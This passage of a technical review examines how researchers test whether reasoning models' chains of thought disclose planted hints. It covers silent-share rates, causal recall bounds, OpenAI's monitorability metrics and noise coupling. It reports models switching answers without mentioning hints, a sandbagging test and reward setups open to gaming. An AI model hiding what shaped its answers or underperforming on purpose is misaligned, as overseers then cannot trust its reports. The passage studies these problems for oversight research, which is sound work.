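Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large version of the test on 12 reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. Besides the professor's opinion and the metadata tag, the hints included an answer the model had supposedly given in an earlier conversation, a description of what an automated grader expected, and a claim of unauthorised access to the answer key. These five types produced 10,276 switched answers, about a third of the hinted runs. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgment in 69.7 per cent of them. The other 30.3 per cent, the *silent share*, had a *silent* rationale (V=0).

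Judges usually require more than a repetition of the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, told their judges to look for a statement that the hint had influenced the model and that suggested it would otherwise have chosen a different option. A rationale that only quotes the professor therefore doesn't count as acknowledging the hint's influence.

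### Results since 2023

The design is older than reasoning models. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained small models to give an answer and a short explanation. A second network inserted words into the input until the answer changed, and the researchers checked whether the explanation contained any of the inserted words. In one example, a text described a man in a black suit, and the model judged that the text neither supported nor contradicted the statement "A tall person in a suit". When the network changed the description to "a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", but its explanation was that a man is not a tall person.

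Atanasova and colleagues tested three datasets, and the highest failure rates on each ranged from 37 to 59 per cent. These are percentages of all test questions, so they are not comparable with later figures. In the set-up that produced the 59 per cent rate, insertions changed 67 per cent of the answers, and the explanation left out the inserted words in 88 per cent of those cases (the silent share).

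Turpin and colleagues applied the idea to chains of thought in the same year, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted biasing features, such as a suggested answer, and found that models like GPT-3.5 followed the bias but didn't mention the features in their rationales.

Reasoning models mention hints more often than other models do. In Chua and Evans's tests, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor's opinion in 59 per cent of switched answers, against 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but lacks the reasoning training. The rate depended heavily on the feature. R1 acknowledged a long argument for the wrong option 34 per cent of the time and a black square beside it 25 per cent. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model gave this as its reason for switching. Chua and Evans suspected that older training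 methods had rewarded responses that left the feature out, because those methods scored the whole response on how good it looked. They had GPT-4o score pairs of responses as a stand-in for such a system, and it gave higher scores to the ones that didn't mention the feature.

Chen and colleagues tested six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, they found acknowledgment rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for R1. Young used the same six categories but got 74.8 per cent for R1. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, the judge's broader definition of acknowledgment, and possibly an update to the model by the provider.

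The choice of judge can make a difference of this size. Young also scored the same 10,276 rationales by matching keywords and sending the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The acknowledgment rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent overall, and from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent for the professor hint. Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh of 12 models to first.

Zaman and Srivastava found a much higher silent share in their replication. It was about 80 per cent or more for all three of their small models, on every task and with every type of hint, and nearly 100 per cent for metadata tags and black squares. It fell to about 65 per cent for a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, with the professor hint on one task.

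These figures need two qualifications. First, Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge's verdicts with their own on 100 rationales, and found a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent. Those rates fit a judge that flagged 14 rationales as acknowledging the hint, only 5 of which were among the 16 that the humans had marked. The judge thus counted 86 per cent of the rationales as silent, close to the humans' 84 per cent, although it was wrong about most of those it flagged. Second, some rationales count as silent because the model wrote nothing. With the metadata hint on a set of school science questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct switched its answer and gave a silent rationale in 1,123 cases, but only 109 of those rationales had usable text. Most of the rest were empty or contained only end-of-text markers.

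Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests of this kind will stop finding anything as models improve. That has not happened yet for simple hints. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* takes the rate at which a model follows a hint without mentioning it and subtracts the rate at which it gives the hinted answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference was positive for every model tested, from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. It was close to zero for complex hints, which a model has to decode before using.

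### Taking the size of the effect into account

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model could get a perfect score on these tests by copying the whole prompt into its rationale. They argued that a useful explanation must also leave out what did not matter. They also objected to counting only switched answers. A word that raises an answer's probability from 49 to 51 per cent may switch the answer, while one that raises it from 1 to 49 per cent does not.

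Their alternative inserts many random words, one at a time, and measures how far each one shifts the model's answer probabilities:

D = ½ Σ_y |P(y | with the word) − P(y | without the word)|

The faithfulness score is the correlation between D and V across all insertions. It is high if the explanations mention the influential words and omit the others. For example, inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted the probabilities by 0.70 on the question of whether the horses were scrawny, and the explanation mentioned "joyous".

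The two scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. When Llama 2 70B explained before answering, its silent share was 29 per cent on a set of common-sense questions and 37 per cent on a set of sentence pairs, so the common-sense explanations looked more faithful. But the correlation was 0.04 for the common-sense questions and 0.30 for the sentence pairs. Siegel and colleagues attribute this to long explanations that repeated much of the question, and so mentioned inserted words whether or not those words mattered.

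Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, applied the same idea to concepts already in the question. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the applicants' genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

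For each concept, Matton and colleagues had another language model rewrite the question with the concept changed or removed. They estimated how much this changed the distribution of answers, and correlated that effect with how often the explanations cited the concept as a reason. On 30 questions about social bias, the correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, with wide and overlapping intervals. The results for single questions are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other concept, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it as a reason and always cited her vital signs, which had about a fifth of the effect.

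Both scores use total effects, because the model writes a new explanation each time the question changes. The scores can therefore be high even when the explanation has no influence on the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence of this by removing objects from images and comparing rationales written before the answer with explanations written after it. The later explanations tracked the size of the effects better, although they could not have influenced an answer the model had already given.

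### What the silent share estimates

Write Y(x) for the answer in an ordinary run, Y(x, R(x)), and V(1) for the judge's verdict on the rationale written with the hint. The silent share then estimates

S = P(V(1) = 0 | Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0)

S is the probability that the rationale does not mention the hint, given that the answer switched. Every term comes from ordinary runs, with neither the prompt nor the rationale held fixed while the other changes. S can therefore be estimated without the assumptions needed for mediated effects, but it does not measure the effect along any causal path. It also does not show that the hint caused each switch, since sampling noise and incidental wording can change answers too.

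Because S is a share of the switched answers, it also depends on which answers switch. Suppose a model switches on 100 questions and does not mention the hint on 40 of them. Its developer then trains it to resist hints, and it stops switching on 50 of the 60 questions where it used to acknowledge the hint. The model now switches on 50 questions and does not mention the hint on 40 of them. S has risen from 40 to 80 per cent, even though the model acknowledges the hint as often as before on the questions where it still switches. In Young's study, the average rate of switching ranged from 20.2 per cent for one model to 44.6 per cent for another, so the models' scores come from different sets of questions.

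The measure in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* avoids this problem by counting all runs. It equals the total effect minus the share of hinted runs in which the model follows the hint and acknowledges it. In the example, the training would not change it. It still does not divide the effect between the two paths.

### Two models that ordinary runs cannot distinguish

The silent share determines neither the direct nor the indirect effect, as a simple example shows. Suppose two models, A and B, always write rationale r1 when the prompt contains the hint and r0 when it does not, and neither rationale mentions the hint. Model A bases its answer only on the rationale and gives the hinted answer whenever it has written r1. Model B ignores the rationale and gives the hinted answer whenever the prompt contains the hint.

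| Prompt and rationale | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No hint, r0 (ordinary run) | Other answer | Other answer |
| Hint, r1 (ordinary run) | Hinted answer | Hinted answer |
| Hint, r0 (hybrid) | Other answer | Hinted answer |
| No hint, r1 (hybrid) | Hinted answer | Other answer |
| Natural direct effect | 0 | 1 |
| Total indirect effect | 1 | 0 |
| Silent share | 100% | 100% |

The two models produce the same rationales and the same answers in every ordinary run, so analysing any number of ordinary runs cannot tell them apart. Yet mediation is complete in model A and absent in model B. The pure indirect effect is also 1 for A and 0 for B, because neither model has an interaction between prompt and rationale.

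If r1 mentions the hint, the silent share is zero for both models, but the effects are unchanged. If a model behaves like A on a fraction q of questions and like B on the rest, and mentions the hint on a fraction m of each group, its silent share is 1 − m and its natural direct effect is 1 − q. Since m and q can independently take any value from 0 to 1, knowing the silent share does not narrow the range of the natural direct effect, or the reverse.

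Real data are much like the example, where each rationale appears under only one prompt, because models almost never write the same several hundred words twice. If the same text did appear under both prompts, a researcher could compare the answers that followed it and learn something about the direct effect. The researcher can still tell A and B apart with a single hybrid run, by placing r0 after the prompt with the hint. B then gives the hinted answer and A gives the other one.

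Model A would produce the results that Turpin and colleagues reported, even though in model A the question affects the answer only through the chain of thought. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* gives a common reading of the study, as a rough test, and rejection, of the idea that the question affects the answer only in this way. On this reading, the study held the chain of thought approximately constant, because the biasing feature changed the answer and none of the rationales mentioned it. But r0 and r1 can be different arguments for different answers even though both leave out the hint, so keeping V at zero does not keep R constant.

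### Mentioned or not, mediated or not

Siegel and colleagues drew a related distinction between "explanatory" faithfulness, which asks whether an explanation reflects how the model decided, and "causal" faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the explanation. They recommended measuring the two separately. All four combinations of mention and mediation are possible:

| | Hint acts through the text | Hint bypasses the text |
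|---|---|---|
| **Mentioned** | The model decodes a hint in its rationale and answers with the result | The model settles on the hinted answer as it reads the prompt, then cites the hint |
| **Not mentioned** | The hint leads the model to a strained argument, and the argument decides the answer | The rationale supports one option and the model gives the hinted one |

The easiest case for an overseer is a hint that the model decodes in its chain of thought. When models followed complex hints in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, they wrote out the decoding. The answer probably depended on that text, since the models rarely followed these hints without it.

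The "joyous" horses are a clear case of a rationale that mentions a feature without mediating its effect on the answer. Llama 2 70B had already answered when it wrote that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny, so that sentence had no effect on the answer. The mention was still accurate, because the word "joyous" had changed the answer. A rationale written before the answer could also mention a feature without affecting the answer, so coming first is not enough to show mediation.

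Zaman and Srivastava give examples of strained arguments. In one silent rationale, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be free of obstacles, which made the hinted option seem right. In another, it left out glaciers and grasslands, which it had considered when there was no hint. Their mediation estimates show that silent rationales often carry part of a hint's effect. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes a similar mechanism, in which hidden information biases the choices a model makes while reasoning, but the resulting text still sounds plausible. A reader who checks the logic may therefore find no gaps.

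Of the cases where the rationale does not mention the hint, a careful reader who does not know about the hint can spot only the last, because its answer does not follow from the argument.

### Does silence prove unfaithfulness?

Researchers sometimes argue by contradiction that a rationale is unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint that changed the model's answer. If the rationale were faithful, they reason, the model should give the same answer without the hint, because the rationale does not give the hint as a reason. The model gives a different answer, so the rationale cannot be faithful.

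The argument depends on the unstated premise that a faithful rationale mentions everything whose removal would change the answer. No rationale of readable length could do this. Reordering the options or rephrasing the question might also change a model's answer, and nobody expects a rationale to discuss the order of the options. Zaman and Srivastava make use of this point when they reply that a rationale that omits the planted feature may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for difficult steps and not as a full account of the model's reasoning in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*.

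The reply is right that the proof by contradiction cannot show that a rationale was made up to fit an answer, because the proof gives the same result for models A and B. Model A did choose its answer on the basis of its silent rationale, which leaves out only why the model wrote that rationale. In model B, the rationale played no part in choosing the answer.

The reply is still a weak defence of leaving out a decisive factor. Someone who asks why the model chose C when it would otherwise have chosen B will learn nothing from a rationale that omits the hint, whether model A or model B wrote it. Some of these rationales also add a new reason. The one about the electrical path gives a reason that the model did not give without the hint, and a reader would take it as the model's ordinary understanding of the question.

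If the hint caused the switch and the judge is right that the rationale doesn't mention it, the test shows that the rationale omitted a decisive factor. It does not show whether the text the model did write had any influence. A rationale that mentions the hint isn't necessarily faithful either, because it can still misdescribe how the model used the hint. Atanasova and colleagues conceded that an inserted word in their own test might work by drawing the model's attention to another part of the input, which the explanation might correctly describe. They still thought that the explanation should mention the word.

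### Sampling more rationales

Zaman and Srivastava tried to separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness by sampling. If a rationale omits the hint only because it is a compressed account, they reasoned, some other sample should include it. They did not ask for longer rationales, because a model may stop early anyway, and forcing it to continue may produce text unlike anything in its training. They instead drew 128 samples for each hinted question and kept the n samples that gave the hinted answer. If c of these acknowledged the hint, the score for the question is

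faithful@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the probability that k samples drawn at random are all silent, so the score is the probability that at least one of them acknowledges the hint. The reported figure is an average over questions.

The results depended on the type of hint. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b-it reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. The small models' scores barely rose with metadata tags or black squares. Qwen-3-32B improved with all three types of hint, most of all with the professor hint.

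One objection is that the measure selects favourable samples, since any model that occasionally acknowledges the hint will look good given enough attempts. Zaman and Srivastava reply that a steady rise with k fits incomplete reporting but not randomly occurring faithfulness. They also argue that random faithfulness would make the curves grow similarly for all types of hint, perhaps from different starting points, whereas the metadata and black-square curves stay nearly flat.

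Neither reply works. faithful@k can never fall as k increases, whatever the reason a rationale omits the hint. If each sample acknowledges the hint independently with probability p, the expected score is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with k for any p between 0 and 1. Different values of p can also explain the different shapes. In the single-run test, gemma-3-4b-it acknowledged the professor in 17 to 20 per cent of its switched answers and the metadata in less than 1 per cent. Random acknowledgment at rates of 17 and 0.6 per cent would give scores of about 0.95 and 0.09 at k = 16, which is roughly the contrast Zaman and Srivastava observed.

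The judge's mistakes also accumulate. In the 100 rationales annotated by the researchers, the judge wrongly found an acknowledgment in about 11 per cent of those that contained none. If it made such errors independently at that rate, a model that never acknowledged a hint would still have a faithful@16 of about 0.84. The flat curves show that errors were much rarer for metadata and black squares. For the professor hint, a score near 0.9 is hard to interpret without a separate check of the judge.

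faithful@k does measure how acknowledgments are spread over questions. Suppose that a model acknowledges the hint in 20 per cent of samples overall. If the rate is 20 per cent on every question, the score at k = 16 is 0.97. If the model always acknowledges the hint on a fifth of the questions and never on the others, the score is 0.20 for every k. This could be useful to an overseer who can afford to sample many rationales for each question. It does not show that the hint shaped the silent samples. Only the mediation estimates that Zaman and Srivastava offer as further support address that question.

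### Why disclosure matters anyway

It often matters more to an overseer whether a feature influenced an answer than how it did. Suppose a model finds a leaked answer key and uses it in an exam meant to measure its ability. If the rationale mentions the key, the examiner can discard the result. Otherwise, the examiner will overestimate the model's ability, whether the key influenced the answer through the text or by another route. Models A and B would therefore mislead this examiner equally. Even if the text completely mediated the key's effect, an examiner who read a persuasive argument for the right answer would have no reason to suspect the key.

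For this purpose, disclosure is the right thing to measure, and a mediation analysis cannot replace it. The difference between models A and B matters when someone plans to act on the text, for example by correcting a faulty step and letting the model continue. The correction would change model A's answer but not model B's.

Disclosure also depends on the reader. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a monitor can fail even when a rationale is faithful, because the task or the reasoning is too hard for it to judge. The paper therefore recommends reporting results for a specified type of monitor. In planted-feature tests, researchers tell the judges which hint to look for. In Young's study, the judge's prompt named the type of hint and the answer it pointed to. An overseer reading the same rationale would usually have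 to notice the influence without this information.

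## Whether the planted feature caused the switched answer

A rationale that leaves out a feature is at fault only if the feature influenced the answer. If the model would have chosen option C with no professor in the prompt, there was no influence for its rationale to disclose. Every mention test therefore depends on the claim that the planted feature caused the answer. The usual evidence for this claim is weak, since it consists of a different answer in one run without the feature.

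Two things besides the planted feature could explain the switched answer. A model samples its tokens at random, so two runs on the same prompt can end in different answers. Adding a feature to a prompt also changes its wording, and the model may react to the new wording regardless of its meaning.

### Answers the model would have given anyway

The hypothetical model from the four-number example gives the hinted answer with probability p0 = 0.20 in ordinary runs without the hint and p1 = 0.80 in ordinary runs with it. Suppose that, among the hinted answers it gives with the hint in the prompt, a judge finds an acknowledgment 40 per cent of the time. This is the observed mention rate:

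T = P(V(1) = 1 | Y(1) = 1) = 0.40

Out of 100 runs with the hint, the model gives the hinted answer in 80 and acknowledges the hint in 32 of those. But it also gives that answer in 20 out of 100 runs without the hint, so the hint may not have caused the answer in some of the 80.

A *feature-caused answer* is one for which Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. The model gives the hinted answer with the hint, and in the same run, with the same sampling noise, it would have given another answer without it. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, define *causal recall* as the share of these answers for which a monitor detects the hint's influence in the rationale. A monitor here is a language model that does the same job as the judge. In symbols, causal recall is

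ρ = P(V(1) = 1 | Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0)

This differs from one minus the silent share in where Y(0) comes from. To find switched answers, researchers compare two separate runs, each with its own noise. On any one question, the run without the hint carries no information about the noise in the run with it. In the example, the run without the hint gives some other answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the hint mattered in the other run. Researchers would count 64 per cent of pairs as switched, and the mention rate among those would still be 0.40. Requiring a switch therefore does not reduce the share of answers that the model would have given anyway. It does help when researchers pool many questions, because it discards more pairs from the questions on which the model often gives the hinted answer without the hint.

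### Bounds on causal recall

Ordinary runs cannot determine causal recall, but they do limit it. Let a be the probability of a feature-caused answer, b the probability that the hint puts the model off an answer it would otherwise have given (Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1), and c the probability of the hinted answer either way. Then p1 = a + c and p0 = b + c, so

a = p1 − p0 + b ≥ p1 − p0

Dividing by p1 gives the share of hinted answers that the feature caused, π = a/p1. This share is at least

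R = (p1 − p0) / p1

In the example R = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, so the hint caused at least 60 of the 80 hinted answers. Statisticians call π the *probability of necessity*. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) gives the classical limits on π, which go back to Pearl and to Tian and Pearl. The lower limit is R, or zero if R is negative, and the upper limit is the smaller of 1 and (1 − p0)/p1. Here the upper limit is 1, so the hint may have caused all 80. That would require the hint to steer the model away from the answer in other runs, perhaps because the model rejects appeals to authority. If the hint never has this effect, an assumption called monotonicity, then b = 0 and π = R.

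The observed mention rate is a weighted average over the two groups of hinted answers. Writing η for the mention rate among answers that would have come anyway,

T = πρ + (1 − π)η

Nothing in the data restricts η, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the largest possible causal recall, T/π, and since π is at least R, this is at most T/R. Setting η to 1 gives the smallest, 1 − (1 − T)/π, which is at least 1 − (1 − T)/R. Hence

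max(0, (T + R − 1)/R) ≤ ρ ≤ min(1, T/R)

With T = 0.40 and R = 0.75, causal recall lies between 0.15/0.75 = 0.20 and 0.40/0.75 ≈ 0.53. The table gives the two extreme cases as counts per 100 runs with the hint.

| | Lowest recall: hint acknowledged | Lowest recall: silent | Highest recall: hint acknowledged | Highest recall: silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers the hint caused** | 12 | 48 | 32 | 28 |
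| **Hinted answers that would have come anyway** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Causal recall** | 0.20 | | 0.53 | |

Both cases have 80 hinted answers and 32 acknowledgments. Fu and colleagues prove that every value in between is also possible under some joint distribution consistent with the observed rates. Monotonicity does not narrow the range, because in both cases the hint never stops the model from giving the hinted answer when it would have given that answer without the hint.

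The observed rate of 0.40 also lies in the range. It equals causal recall if the model acknowledges the hint equally often in both groups, which researchers implicitly assume when they report T as a disclosure rate. This assumption could plausibly fail in either direction. A model might mention that the professor agrees with a conclusion it has already reached, but omit any mention of the professor when it is deferring. Or it might discuss the professor at length only when the hint changes its answer.

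When neither limit is cut off at 0 or 1, the width of the range is (1 − R)/R, or p0/(p1 − p0), which is one third in the example. Lowering p0 narrows the range, while running the model more often only makes the estimates of the two limits more precise. If the model gave the hinted answer only 2 per cent of the time without the hint, the width would be 0.02/0.78, or less than 0.03, and with p0 = 0 causal recall would equal T exactly. Multiple-choice questions are therefore poorly suited to these tests, since a model that guesses among four options gives the hinted one a quarter of the time.

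Guan, Xie and Baker of OpenAI derived equivalent bounds in a research note, *Beyond g-mean²: complementary metrics for monitorability*, released on 20 October 2026. Fu and colleagues acknowledge the note but derived their bounds independently.

### OpenAI's sensitivity metric is the upper bound

OpenAI had built a correction for the base rate into its own tests before anyone published these bounds. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues noted that nobody can tell whether the hint caused any particular hinted answer, so they settled for a minimum standard. Since the hint must have caused at least a fraction R of the hinted answers, a useful monitor should flag at least that fraction. A monitor that flags a fraction T gets a sensitivity of T/R, capped at 1.

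This *minimal-criterion sensitivity* is min(1, T/R), the upper bound on causal recall. Using it as the score assumes that as many of the monitor's flags as possible fall on feature-caused answers. In the example the monitor scores 0.53, although its causal recall may be only 0.20. If it flagged 75 per cent of the hinted answers it would score 1, but it could still miss a third of the feature-caused ones. The metric can overstate causal recall most when the hint has little effect. If a hint raises the probability of an answer from 0.30 to 0.32, R is 0.0625, and a monitor that flags one hinted answer in sixteen scores 1, although the lower bound on its causal recall is zero.

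A change in the base rate can also look like a change in the monitor. Suppose training leaves p1 at 0.80 and T at 0.40, but the model now gives the hinted answer 28 per cent of the time on its own. R falls to 0.65, the upper bound rises from 0.53 to 0.62, and the lower bound falls from 0.20 to 0.08. Someone who saw only the sensitivity score would conclude that the model had become easier to monitor.

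Fu and colleagues found results that diverge in this way. They used three methods to train three open models to explain in their rationales what role an inserted hint, piece of evidence or incentive had played. They then scored each model with three monitors on twelve tasks. They calculated each score by multiplying one of the two bounds by specificity, the share of other answers that the monitor correctly left unflagged. The average score rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor with the upper bound, and in 26 with the lower bound. On one task with hints in logic puzzles, the score for Qwen3.5-4B rose by 12.45 points with the upper bound but fell by 6.22 with the lower.

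Before training, the models' upper and lower bounds differed by 4 to 9 points out of 100 on average, so base rates on these tasks usually left little room for doubt. However, the training gives a reason to check both bounds. In their reinforcement learning, Fu and colleagues gave the highest reward to any response that gave the target answer and credited the inserted material, whether or not the material had changed the answer. A model could earn that reward by crediting a hint for answers it would have given anyway. This would raise η, and therefore T and the upper bound, even if causal recall stayed the same.

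Evidence about η would help locate the true value within the range. Guan and colleagues wrote transcripts by hand in which the model mentions the inserted material but gives the target answer for some other reason, and their monitor rarely flagged them. If η were zero for real rationales too, causal recall in the running example would be between 0.40 and 0.53. This is encouraging, but a hand-written transcript can make the other reason much clearer than a model's own rationale would.

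### Using a hint without needing it

Sometimes a hint contributes to an answer that the model would have given without it. Guan and colleagues describe a model that follows a hint with probability 0.8 and otherwise guesses among four options. It gives the hinted answer 85 per cent of the time with the hint and 25 per cent without it. They attribute 0.80 of the 0.85, or 16 in every 17 hinted answers, to the hint.

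Fu and colleagues get a smaller share from the same numbers. They assume that whether the model follows the hint is independent of what it would have answered without it. Under that assumption, the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway in a quarter of the runs in which it follows the hint. It therefore uses the hint in 80 per cent of runs, but the hint changes the answer in only 60 per cent, and only 12 in 17 hinted answers are feature-caused.

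Both counts are correct, for different questions. Someone who asks what the model relied on would also want to hear about the hint in the other 20 per cent of runs, and a rationale that mentions it there is accurate. Causal recall ignores those runs. It suits an examiner who wants to know which results a leaked answer key changed, but it is less suitable for studying how a model reasons. A high η also need not reflect badly on the monitor, because many of the mentions in those runs may be true.

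### Why a fixed seed does not settle the matter

A researcher can try to observe Y(1) and Y(0) together by fixing the random seed and running the model with and without the hint. However, the same random numbers can produce different counterfactuals depending on how the sampler uses them.

Suppose a model answers in a single token, either C or something else, and the sampler uses one random number u to choose that token. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into a segment for each option, with length equal to the option's probability, and picks the option whose segment contains u. One sampler always puts C first. Another puts the more probable option first, as some real samplers do. The probabilities come from the running example.

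| Value of u | C first, no hint | C first, hint | Most probable first, no hint | Most probable first, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | C | C | other | C |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | other | C | other | C |
| 0.8 to 1 | other | other | C | other |

Both samplers answer C 20 per cent of the time without the hint and 80 per cent with it. When the runs with and without the hint share a seed, the sampler that puts C first implies that the hint caused 75 per cent of the C answers given with it. The sorting sampler implies that the hint caused all of them and also prevented a C answer in 20 per cent of runs. These shares, 75 and 100 per cent, are the lower and upper bounds on the probability of necessity.

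The natural effects avoid this problem because each of their terms is the average of a single potential outcome. Causal recall depends on two potential outcomes in the same run, so it needs a *coupling*, a rule for how the noise in one run corresponds to the noise in the other. Chatzi and colleagues state such a rule, as do Ravfogel and colleagues (2025). Once researchers have stated a coupling, they can count feature-caused answers directly. The count depends on the coupling as well as the model, so another coupling with the same token probabilities may give a different count. Fu and colleagues make the narrower point that reusing a nominal seed does not by itself show that the second run replayed the first run's random state.

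Long rationales make replay harder. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) calculated how often two runs pick the same token when their probabilities have drifted slightly apart. The best possible rule, called maximal coupling, makes the runs agree with probability one minus the total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two synthetic distributions over 32 tokens at a distance of 0.18, that is 82 per cent. Sharing the random number between runs and keeping the tokens in a fixed order gave 41 per cent, and sorting them by probability gave 9 per cent. Mahale stresses that only the 82 per cent carries over to other cases. With different synthetic distributions at the same distance, sorting sometimes did better than a fixed order.

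Even under maximal coupling, two long rationales will almost always diverge. If the hint shifts each token's distribution by only 0.01, the chance that the runs are still identical after 500 tokens is 0.99 to the power 500, or less than 1 per cent. Once they diverge, the 501st random number is used to sample a token in a different sentence in each run, and there is no obvious reason to treat it as the same noise in both.

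Many mention tests run the model at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable token. There is then no sampling noise to couple, so the edit to the prompt must have caused any switch in the answer. But this requires reproducible computation, which a service handling many users' requests at once may not provide. Mahale cites a test by He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero included 80 different versions, all identical for the first 102 tokens and diverging at the 103rd. Temperature zero also restricts the test to what caused the model's single most favoured course of reasoning, while users mostly see sampled ones. When two options are nearly tied at this setting, a trivial edit is enough to switch the answer.

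### Keeping only the questions where the hint works

The bounds require p1 to exceed p0, so researchers have to drop questions on which the hint had no positive effect. This selection can mislead, because they have to estimate p0 and p1 from a limited number of runs, and noise alone will make a hint with no effect appear to work on about half the questions.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, corrected their method for this reason. They had kept every question with a positive estimated effect. Requiring an effect of at least 1.96 standard errors would be an improvement, but it creates a winner's curse if the same runs are then used for scoring. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer to a question 30 per cent of the time with or without the hint. With 30 runs under each prompt, the standard error of the difference is about 0.12, so the question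 passes only if chance produces an apparent effect of at least about 0.23. Every hint with no effect that passes will therefore look fairly strong, so R will be too high and the range for causal recall will look narrower than it is.

To solve this, they use 60 per cent of the runs to decide whether a question qualifies and the remaining 40 per cent to score it. Chance results in the selection runs then do not affect the estimate. A little of the bias remains, because they still discard a question if the effect in the scoring runs is not positive.

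The correction changed one of OpenAI's findings. In a test of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, a model had seemed to become harder to monitor late in its reinforcement learning. Manual inspection suggested that the model had stopped sandbagging. Many of its wrong answers differed from the wrong answer it had been offered, and the monitor was being marked down for not detecting sandbagging that had not occurred. Under the new rule, fewer than 10 per cent of questions qualified from about step 600 onwards, and Guan and colleagues treat results below that threshold as too unreliable to report.

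Strict selection leaves little data. For three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, an average of 16 to 17 per cent of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, qualified for the hint test. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the average was 3 to 5 per cent, which is below OpenAI's threshold. The selection is also unstable. When the runs were redrawn 100 times, 24 to 31 of the 445 GPQA questions qualified in every draw, depending on the model, and 252 to 289 never did. On MATH, 2 to 6 of 500 questions qualified every time.

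Hints also change different models' answers on different questions, so two models tested on the same dataset are scored on different subsets of it. Stronger hints would keep more questions in the score, but a hint that is strong for one model may be weak for another. The questions that remain are also those on which hints easily change a model's answer, and how often the model discloses a hint on these questions may not be typical.

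### An edit changes more than the feature

If a researcher has enough runs to be sure that p1 exceeds p0, the edit to the prompt had an effect, but the planted feature may not be the part of the edit that caused it. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem with medical exam questions in *Compared to What?*. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 case descriptions by changing words such as "male" and "he", and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, the model changed its answer in 14.1 per cent of cases, so the first figure alone does not show that the model is sensitive to gender.

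The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9 per cent cannot be read as a measure of gender's influence. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives a 95 per cent interval for the difference of about −2 to +4 percentage points, so gender may still have had a small effect.

Yang and colleagues connect this to an assumption from epidemiology called *treatment-variation irrelevance*. A treatment often comes in several versions, and its effect is well defined only if they all produce the same outcome. For a prompt, write Y(1, w) for the answer when the feature is present in the wording w. The assumption is that

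Y(1, w) = Y(1, w′) for all wordings w and w′ that express the feature

The feature needs a consistency condition like the one on the rationale. A patient's gender can appear as a pronoun, a title or an entry on a form, and a language model may respond differently to each. A specific change of tokens has a definite effect, but "the effect of gender" does not, because every edit changes gender through some particular wording. Coupling the noise does not help, since the two prompts still differ in wording when the noise is identical.

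Researchers can deal with multiple versions of the treatment by specifying it so narrowly that only one remains, for example by making claims about a single sentence rather than about professors' opinions in general. They can also try many wordings and check that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues settled for an average effect over the wordings they used, and asked whether it was larger than the effect of an edit that changes no meaning.

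### Comparing with a paraphrase

The comparison is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the edit being tested. As Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens that a model paraphrased in a set of patient descriptions from 5 to 60 per cent, the rate of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 per cent on one triage question and from 5 to 13 per cent on another. A paraphrase that changes more text than the edit would therefore hide the edit's effect, and one that changes less would exaggerate it. Yang and colleagues had a language model produce paraphrases that changed nearly the same share of tokens as each edit, usually to within half a percentage point.

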